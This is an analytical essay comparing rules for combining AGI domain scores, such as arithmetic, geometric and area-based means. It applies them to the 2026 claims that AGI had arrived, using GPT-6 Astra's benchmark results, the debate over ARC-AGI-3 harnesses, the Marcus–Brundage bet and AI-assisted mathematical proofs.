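A system with full marks in nine domains and none for long-term memory storage would have an AGI Score of 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its performance. That comparison fits badly with adding up the scores, because a car without a fuel pump won't run even if every other part is perfect.

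Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an average lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. He thought general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain, and he replaced the average with a family of formulas called generalized means. If the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ run from 0 to 1, then:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

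The exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Lower values of p give the weakest scores more influence. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

| p | Name of the mean | Scores of 90 and 10 | Scores of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50 | 50 |
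| 0 | Geometric | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 18 | 50 |
| Toward minus infinity | Minimum | 10 | 50 |

The balanced system gets 50 under every rule, while the uneven one gets anything from 50 down to 10.

Fourati did not want to pick a single exponent. He plotted M(p) as a curve from p = −1 to p = 1 and took its average height, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of the interval:

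area score = ½ × (area under M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1)

He chose this interval because the arithmetic mean seemed too lenient to him, while exponents far below zero gave scores too close to zero to show progress. These are sensible reasons for wanting a usable scale, but they don't show that minds work this way.

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are, and calculating the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaced every zero with a floor of 0.000001, one millionth of full marks. The last column below shows the results for GPT-5 with a floor of 1 per cent instead.

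| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Area score | 7% | 24% | 36% |

### Working out the geometric mean by hand

Fourati used 50 per cent for GPT-5's working memory, which is why his arithmetic mean is 58 per cent and not 57. The product of the nine scores above zero is:

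0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072

The tenth score is the floor that stands in for the zero in memory storage. With Fourati's floor:

(0.009072 × 0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.157, or about 16 per cent

With a floor of 1 per cent:

(0.009072 × 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 0.394, or about 39 per cent

Nothing about GPT-5 differs between the two calculations. Each time the floor shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the grade halves, so a floor of one billionth gives about 8 per cent. (The corrected 40 per cent for working memory matters much less. It lowers the geometric mean from 16 to 15 per cent and the area score from 24 to 23.)

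Fourati describes the floor as the lowest ability a test can detect, but no practical test can detect an ability of one in a million. A system that succeeds at 1 per cent of memory tasks has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of failing 100 in a row. A grader who has seen 100 failures therefore can't tell whether the floor should be a hundredth or a millionth, and the choice changes the grade by more than a factor of two.

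The floor also distorts what counts as progress. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for memory storage and is otherwise the same. The arithmetic mean rises from 58 to 61 per cent, while the geometric mean jumps from 16 to 55. Most of that jump comes from the first percentage point of memory, which alone raises the geometric mean to 39. Perfecting GPT-5's vision would raise it only from 16 to 17 per cent. Fourati concludes that fixing one critical deficit can greatly improve a system. That may be true, but the formula would produce the same jump even if the missing ability mattered little to general intelligence.

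The area score reduces the problem but does not remove it. Because GPT-5 has a zero in one domain, its curve stays close to zero for negative exponents, and that half of the interval contributes less than 1 of the 24 points. For a system that fails completely in one domain, the area score is in effect a little under half of a fairly lenient mean.

### What could justify a rule

GPT-5's ten scores can give 58, 24 or 16 per cent depending on the rule used to combine them, so a grader needs a reason for choosing one rule. One possible reason is how many abilities a task needs. Suppose every task needs exactly one of the ten abilities, each ability is needed equally often, and GPT-5's scores are its chances of success. It would then complete 58 per cent of tasks, the arithmetic mean. If every task needed two different abilities, and success at one were independent of success at the other, it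 would complete about 33 per cent. If every task needed all ten, it would complete none. Hendrycks and colleagues say complex tasks rarely use a single domain, which counts against the arithmetic mean, but neither they nor Fourati measured how many abilities a typical task needs.

Fourati's main evidence comes from studies of people, which have found that limits on working memory and processing speed hold back children's reasoning. He infers that abilities constrain one another in general. A missing ability need not have the same effect in a machine. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing with no long-term memory storage, so that gap evidently didn't hold back those abilities, though it would rule out a job that depends on remembering what a client said last month.

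Not every domain on the list is essential, either. An adult who is completely deaf, scores zero for auditory processing and has full marks in the other nine domains would have an AGI Score of 90 per cent. The geometric mean with Fourati's floor would be 25 per cent, and the harmonic mean practically zero. Nobody would conclude from this that the person lacked general intelligence. A rule that lowers the total so much for a single zero should cover only abilities that a general mind cannot do without, and a classification of human abilities doesn't identify those.

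To support the area score, Fourati compared it with results on other tests. GPT-5's area score of 24 per cent was closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 10 or 18 per cent depending on the version, than its arithmetic mean was. GPT-4's area score of 7 per cent was close to the roughly 6 per cent it scored on a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because a model's percentage on a test depends on how hard the designers made the questions. Fourati's own appendix lists results for the later GPT-5.1 that range from 1 per cent on one mathematics contest to 94 per cent on another, so somebody could find a benchmark to match almost any grade.

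Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that adding scores assumes a point means the same amount of improvement in each domain, and that putting every domain on a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't make this true. Adding also lets a high score in one domain offset a low score in another, which may be harmless in a descriptive index but unacceptable in a particular use. Anyone who uses the total to draw conclusions about tasks outside the test also has to show that it predicts performance on them.

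To test whether a total predicts performance, a researcher needs the ten domain scores and the results on outside tasks for many systems. AGI Scores have been published for only two models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so every scoring rule in Fourati's family ranks it at least as high. Its better performance on outside tasks therefore can't show which rule is right.

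The rule for combining scores often makes little difference to rankings. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, combines three category scores for each of 26 models. Switching between arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means moved no model by more than three places, but it did change the grades. For example, a model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 70 from the arithmetic mean and 54 from the harmonic mean (the paper prints 50.6). A general factor that made the models' category scores rise and fall together would produce stable rankings like these.

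The choice of mean can still change the ranking of closely matched models with different weaknesses. Fourati lists the results of four models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 58.2 against 56.5, but it scored only 3.5 per cent on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2. The geometric mean reverses the order, with about 42 for Claude and 40 for GPT-5.1. No score on the list is zero, so the floor doesn't affect this result. A company has good reason to care about the screen test if it wants software to operate its computers, but can ignore it if it wants help with science questions.

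Reynolds gives the example of a hypothetical law firm that has to make such a choice. The firm wants an AI system to draft research memos on two kinds of employment question, with lawyers checking the drafts. It will tolerate serious defects in 3 per cent of finished memos but no untraceable citations. On the first kind of question, 1 memo in 200 is defective, while on the second, 18 in 200 are, and two of those still contain untraceable citations. Excellent results on the first kind don't help a client who asks the second, so the firm should approve the first use and reject the second. The firm can justify not letting strengths offset weaknesses by pointing to its intended use of the system and the harm a defective memo could cause, without any theory of intelligence.

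The dispute matters less near the top of the scale. A model can fail four domains completely and still have an AGI Score of 60 per cent, but a model that scores above 90 cannot have failed any domain completely, and one that scores 95 must be at least half complete in its weakest domain. Khoja and Hiscott report that Khoja, a co-author of the AGI Score, gave a 50 per cent chance that a publicly released model would exceed 95 per cent by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance that one would by the end of 2030. Such a model would need to have substantially solved the memory problem, whichever mean the grader used.

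### Whether notes and tools count as memory

A grader who wants to take off points for a missing ability has to decide when it is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of covering a weakness with a strength. A developer can make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by feeding it a long record of earlier work each time, or for its unreliable recall by letting it search the internet. The researchers argue that long records take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and stop working when a task takes days or weeks. Search retrieves facts, but it doesn't give a model a lasting memory of its own experience.

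These are good reasons to doubt that the workarounds are equivalent to memory, but a grader can test them because they are claims about performance. In one example task, a system must recall an address that somebody mentioned earlier in the day. A system that writes the address in a file and looks it up later does what a person with a notebook does. In another, the system must format a balance sheet to a new standard discussed that week. Notes may be enough for that too, if the system knows when to consult them. Notes are less likely to help with a skill that people learn through months of practice and could not fully write down.

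The amount of memory a system has outside the model can greatly change its results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the standard harness keeps notes that the model chooses, while the other also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score came with a lower reasoning setting, so extra thinking time doesn't explain it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the preserved reasoning to a person remembering what they have just tried.

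Evidence like this could justify a penalty for missing memory, because the model stayed the same while its memory changed. It shows that forgetting its own reasoning held Astra back in those games. It doesn't show that Astra can learn over weeks, which the AGI Score's memory domain is meant to cover, and we can conclude little from it about tasks that fit into a single request.

Whether to count notes as memory also matters far more under some scoring rules than others. If a grader gave GPT-5 30 per cent for memory storage because it could use a notebook, its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while its area score would rise from 24 to about 55 per cent. A grader can avoid the choice by publishing one score for the model alone and another for the model with its tools. An employer will mostly want the score with tools, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself can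 learn needs the score without them.

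## How the scales judged the claims of 2026

The two men who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived used none of the scales researchers had proposed. Brockman had given a percentage in the spring, but he never said what it was a percentage of.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (April 2026), Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Huang that AGI already existed. "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there," Brockman replied. He was using his "own personal definition", and said where to draw the line was more of a "vibe" than science. He expected AGI within a couple of years, still uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people use a computer for.

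His figure could be a degree (the share of such tasks that OpenAI's models could do), a distance (how much of the work OpenAI had finished) or a measure of how convinced he was. He added that "maybe a little bit more" would be enough, which sounds like a distance. But he also estimated that new models had recently gone from doing about 20 per cent of a user's tasks to about 80 per cent. The second number is close to his figure and would make it a degree, though he did not connect the two. Nobody can check the figure on any of these readings, because he did not list the tasks or say how much work there was.

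In the spring, according to R&D World, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed in the sense that an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His definition is a threshold test, and a poor one for generality, because a single lucky app would pass it.

By September, Brockman had stopped giving percentages. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, just before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. At the launch he was more definite about his own threshold, telling reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He also said that AGI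 had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such a gradual arrival would be a good argument for grading progress by degree, but he used it to support the claim that AGI had arrived.

Huang wrote on 6 September that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips had trained Astra and promised that 400,000 more were "coming online next" (Revell quotes the post in full). He had called the AGI milestone senseless on a recent earnings call, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Gary Marcus replied within hours of the post that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang sells the chips, which is a good reason to ask him for evidence but doesn't make his claim false.

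### What anyone had tested

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, went looking for the missing evidence. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) came out on 10 September and set Astra against tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. Several recent tests had direct results:

| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
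| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |

For two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied on results from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it originates something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. Borrowing results is reasonable when a newer model can do everything an older one could, but the imitation game depends heavily on style. GPT-4.5 passed it only when given a persona, so a model that is better at mathematics could be worse at passing for a person.

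The society also noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. Its survey of older tests includes the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and a "robot student" test. Some of these are awkward to apply to a language model. The coffee test, for example, requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so the result would depend on the robot as well as the model.

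When parts of a scale are untested, a careful grader would report a range for the total rather than count the missing results as zeros. Suppose a scale has ten equally weighted parts, and a system averages 70 per cent on the six tested parts. Its total could be from 42 per cent, if it scored zero on the other four, to 82 per cent, if it got full marks on them. The society gave Astra no total. It stressed that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and treated the scores as evidence about several dimensions of intelligence.

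Those scores do bear on Brockman's standard from April, that AGI would handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld and scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, another test of such work. Test designers choose hard tasks, so these figures probably understate how much of an ordinary user's work Astra could do, but they do not support saying that Astra met his standard.

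Astra scored 61 points on a broad index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. That was the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra made fewer false statements than its predecessor and was better at long pieces of knowledge work, but it was worse at reasoning over long texts, scientific programming and banking support. Gains and losses like these can cancel out in an average. If such an index measures general intelligence and Astra reached AGI, then Fable 5.1 had reached it too.

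### Two scores for the same games

Astra's most famous result was its score on ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI's launch announcement gave as 99.9 per cent. That was the score with the harness that preserves the model's reasoning, against 62.7 per cent with the standard one. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
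|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered far more than the setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why in July. After each move, the test's harness threw away the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

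The top row of the table suggests the second change may matter as much as the first. With reasoning set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score rose from 35 to 97 per cent. Keeping a usable record of the game probably accounts for much of that gain.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which is still a roughly eightfold improvement.

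Chollet's argument that developers can supply a system's skill helps decide how much credit the higher score deserves. If a harness contained strategies for the games, its engineers would have supplied part of the skill. OpenAI's harness used general features that any developer can switch on and that work the same way for a spreadsheet as for a game. The 99.9 per cent is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra can do in these games when it can remember them. TNW also reports that another model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A grader would need to know what Nvidia put into the harness before giving Claude the same credit.

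Astra may play as well as people do whichever harness it uses. OpenAI estimated from ARC's records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. Astra's lower score, 62.7 per cent, could well be above the human average, though it came from a different set of games, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

ARC Prize, which made the test, was not persuaded that Astra was AGI. It called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers "a very specific part of AGI", and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the median person who finished it, which is impressive evidence of fast learning. But counting moves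 leaves out any practice the model had before it saw the games, which Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account.

### Ten tasks and four stages

Some people had written down their standards well before Astra. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a public bet on ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, asked whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

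1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot, characters and motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
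7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. For the bet to be fair on those terms, Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

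AI can fail any two tasks completely and still pass. But three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so it has to manage at least one of those to reach eight. The list is mixed because Marcus took it from two of his essays, one about AGI and the other about matching leading humans. Very few people could write an Oscar-quality screenplay, so failing that task is weak evidence against a machine's general intelligence.

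The bet also refers to "AI systems" in the plural. If one system can watch the films while another writes the code, a collection of narrow programs could win it. Marcus was stricter when he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

The bet has a year to run, and a panel of judges will decide it. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, an unsigned news summary, reports that after Huang's post Marcus counted only one or two of the ten tasks as done. The fourth and tenth are the strongest candidates. For the fourth, Astra mastered ARC's unfamiliar games, though these are much simpler than most commercial video games. For the tenth, OpenAI used Astra to turn a major new proof into computer-checkable form, but the task requires this for "arbitrary proofs", not just one. The biographies and legal briefs look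 harder, because the task allows no invented cases and, by OpenAI's own figure, Astra made things up 4.2 per cent of the time.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Forrester's analysts complained that he had helped write the definition behind the AGI Score but answered Huang with ten tasks that partly describe superintelligence. The tasks were older than Astra, so he had not invented them to exclude it. Still, a critic with two standards can always cite the stricter one, and Marcus would be more convincing if he explained why the ten tasks were the right standard for Huang's claim.

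Forrester had published its own scale, with four stages of AGI, in August 2025. Its analysts put Astra at the first stage, "competent", because it built its own tools, learned during a session and could clarify goals with a user. This is a form of graded credit, and it helps that Forrester set the standard in advance. But Forrester described a competent AGI as one that works "within a specific domain under close supervision", and a good narrow system could meet that description. The evidence for tool-building also came from a special setup in which Astra could run its own code. ARC Prize advised readers to treat those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help.

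### Mathematics as the hardest case

On 8 September, two days after Huang's post, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also found with AI.

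These theorems are harder to dismiss as evidence of general intelligence than chess, which a machine could win by searching. Mathematicians had tried to prove them for generations, and no engineer could have given a model the answers. In the Nature Comment, Chen and colleagues reserved their highest level of evidence for revolutionary breakthroughs, and these results are reasonable candidates.

The Navier–Stokes proof, though, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, as the AGI Society pointed out. Astra then helped to formalize and verify it. Outsiders had tested Astra on many other tasks, but they could not test the unreleased model. A grader who combined the proof with Astra's public test record would therefore be grading OpenAI rather than a single model. That is a fair way to measure a field's progress, as Nilsson's employment test does, but it is not evidence that either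 model is general.

Even if a single model had done both, the theorem alone would be weaker evidence of generality than its fame suggests. Almost everyone has general intelligence, yet nobody had solved the problem, so general intelligence does not make such a proof likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a generally intelligent system running as thousands of agents had a 10 per cent chance of finding the proof, and that a system good only at mathematics had a 5 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and an observer who had put the chance that the system was generally intelligent at 20 per cent would raise it only to 33 per cent.

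The second figure, the chance for a purely mathematical system, is more debatable. Brockman gave a reason to raise it when he told Kantrowitz that developers had begun by training models on mathematics and programming, where a "perfect verifier" can mark every answer. Poems are much harder to mark. Developers can therefore give a model almost unlimited practice in mathematics without making it equally good at anything else. But research mathematics is itself varied, which is a reason to lower the figure. Someone working on an open problem has to choose which smaller questions to try, borrow methods from other subjects and notice when an approach is hopeless. A system that does this is generalizing well beyond its practice problems, at least within mathematics.

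GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can be much better at mathematics than at other tasks. According to OpenAI, it solved the longstanding cycle double cover conjecture, which says that every network without a bridge has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8 per cent on ARC's games. The harness caused much of the shortfall, but even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, below the 48 per cent estimated for the average human tester. A person who could settle a famous conjecture would very probably learn a simple puzzle game faster than average. Sol had completed well-known video games, so its trouble was not with games in general.

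A grader could score each result separately for novelty and for autonomy, meaning how much the machine did without human guidance. The Navier–Stokes proof is near the top for novelty. Its autonomy score depends partly on a dispute over the method's origin. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents began with a valuable human idea and deserve less credit for autonomy.

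The two scores can also move in opposite directions. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations can break down with no outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao discussed on his blog. The theorem is arguably more important than OpenAI's, but it would score lower for machine autonomy because the two men directed the work themselves, though they relied heavily on AI. The phrase "proved with AI", which people also use about the Riemann hypothesis, can mean that a machine found the main idea, that it checked the details, or something in between. A grader needs to know what the machine did, because the theorem's importance doesn't show how much credit the machine deserves.

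Tao's distinction between cleverness and intelligence fits these cases. He defines cleverness as the ability to solve hard problems by somewhat ad hoc means, and thinks it is less closely tied to intelligence in AI than in people. Thousands of agents trying different routes, with a computer to reject the failures, could succeed through cleverness in this sense. An observer can't tell from a finished proof whether they did, and would learn more by testing the same system on quite different kinds of problems, particularly ones where nothing can check each attempt.

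### How the verdict changes with the definition

In June 2026, three months before Huang's post, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined a very similar claim. J. E. Aguilera Briones constructed a typical argument that AGI had arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, then judged it by five kinds of definition and by a sixth position that rejects any single definition. The paper's evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so the last column below updates it.

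| What counts as AGI | The paper's verdict | What the results of September 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough | There are more successes to choose from |
| Doing most paid work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly | Test scores still don't supply that evidence |
| Reaching a level for both breadth and performance | No, only "Emerging" | Astra may deserve a higher level, but somebody has to specify the tasks |
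| Matching an educated adult across all mental abilities | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory | Preserved reasoning helps within a game, not over months |
| Learning new skills efficiently | No, after a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 | Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than people |
| No single definition | Refuses to give a verdict | Nothing |

The claim's evidence comes from comparing a machine with "a well-educated adult" on selected tasks, where the machine often did better. The claim seems stronger than it is because the phrase also suggests a more impressive comparison across the adult's whole range of abilities, where the machine had serious gaps.

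The paper concludes that more evidence about what machines can do will not settle the dispute by itself, because the definitions measure different things. That is right about the dispute as a whole, but it understates how much evidence can settle once someone has chosen a definition. The verdict on efficient learning rested partly on a score of 24 per cent, and within a year or so that reason no longer held. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, but its objection was now that ARC Prize's games were too limited a test, rather than that machines did badly at them.

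The researchers Musser interviewed after the launch used definitions that differ in this way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. He sees Astra as an improvement to something that already existed. Joscha Bach, another veteran of AGI research, says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. By his standard, a system that needed most of the internet to get a perfect score on every test in the AGI Society's review would still fall short.

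A defender of Huang could reply that the stricter definitions are too strict, since a machine that does most of an educated adult's job should count whatever its memory is like. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as a legitimate argument for choosing a different definition, and says people should make it openly. It also recommends recording who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. Brockman would fare badly on such a record, since he wrote a private definition and judged whether it had been met, and his company had a product to sell. Huang did not supply a definition.

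Agreeing on a definition would not end every argument. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Two people could adopt Brockman's standard from April, look at Astra's 72.6 per cent on OSWorld, and disagree about how many of the failures matter.
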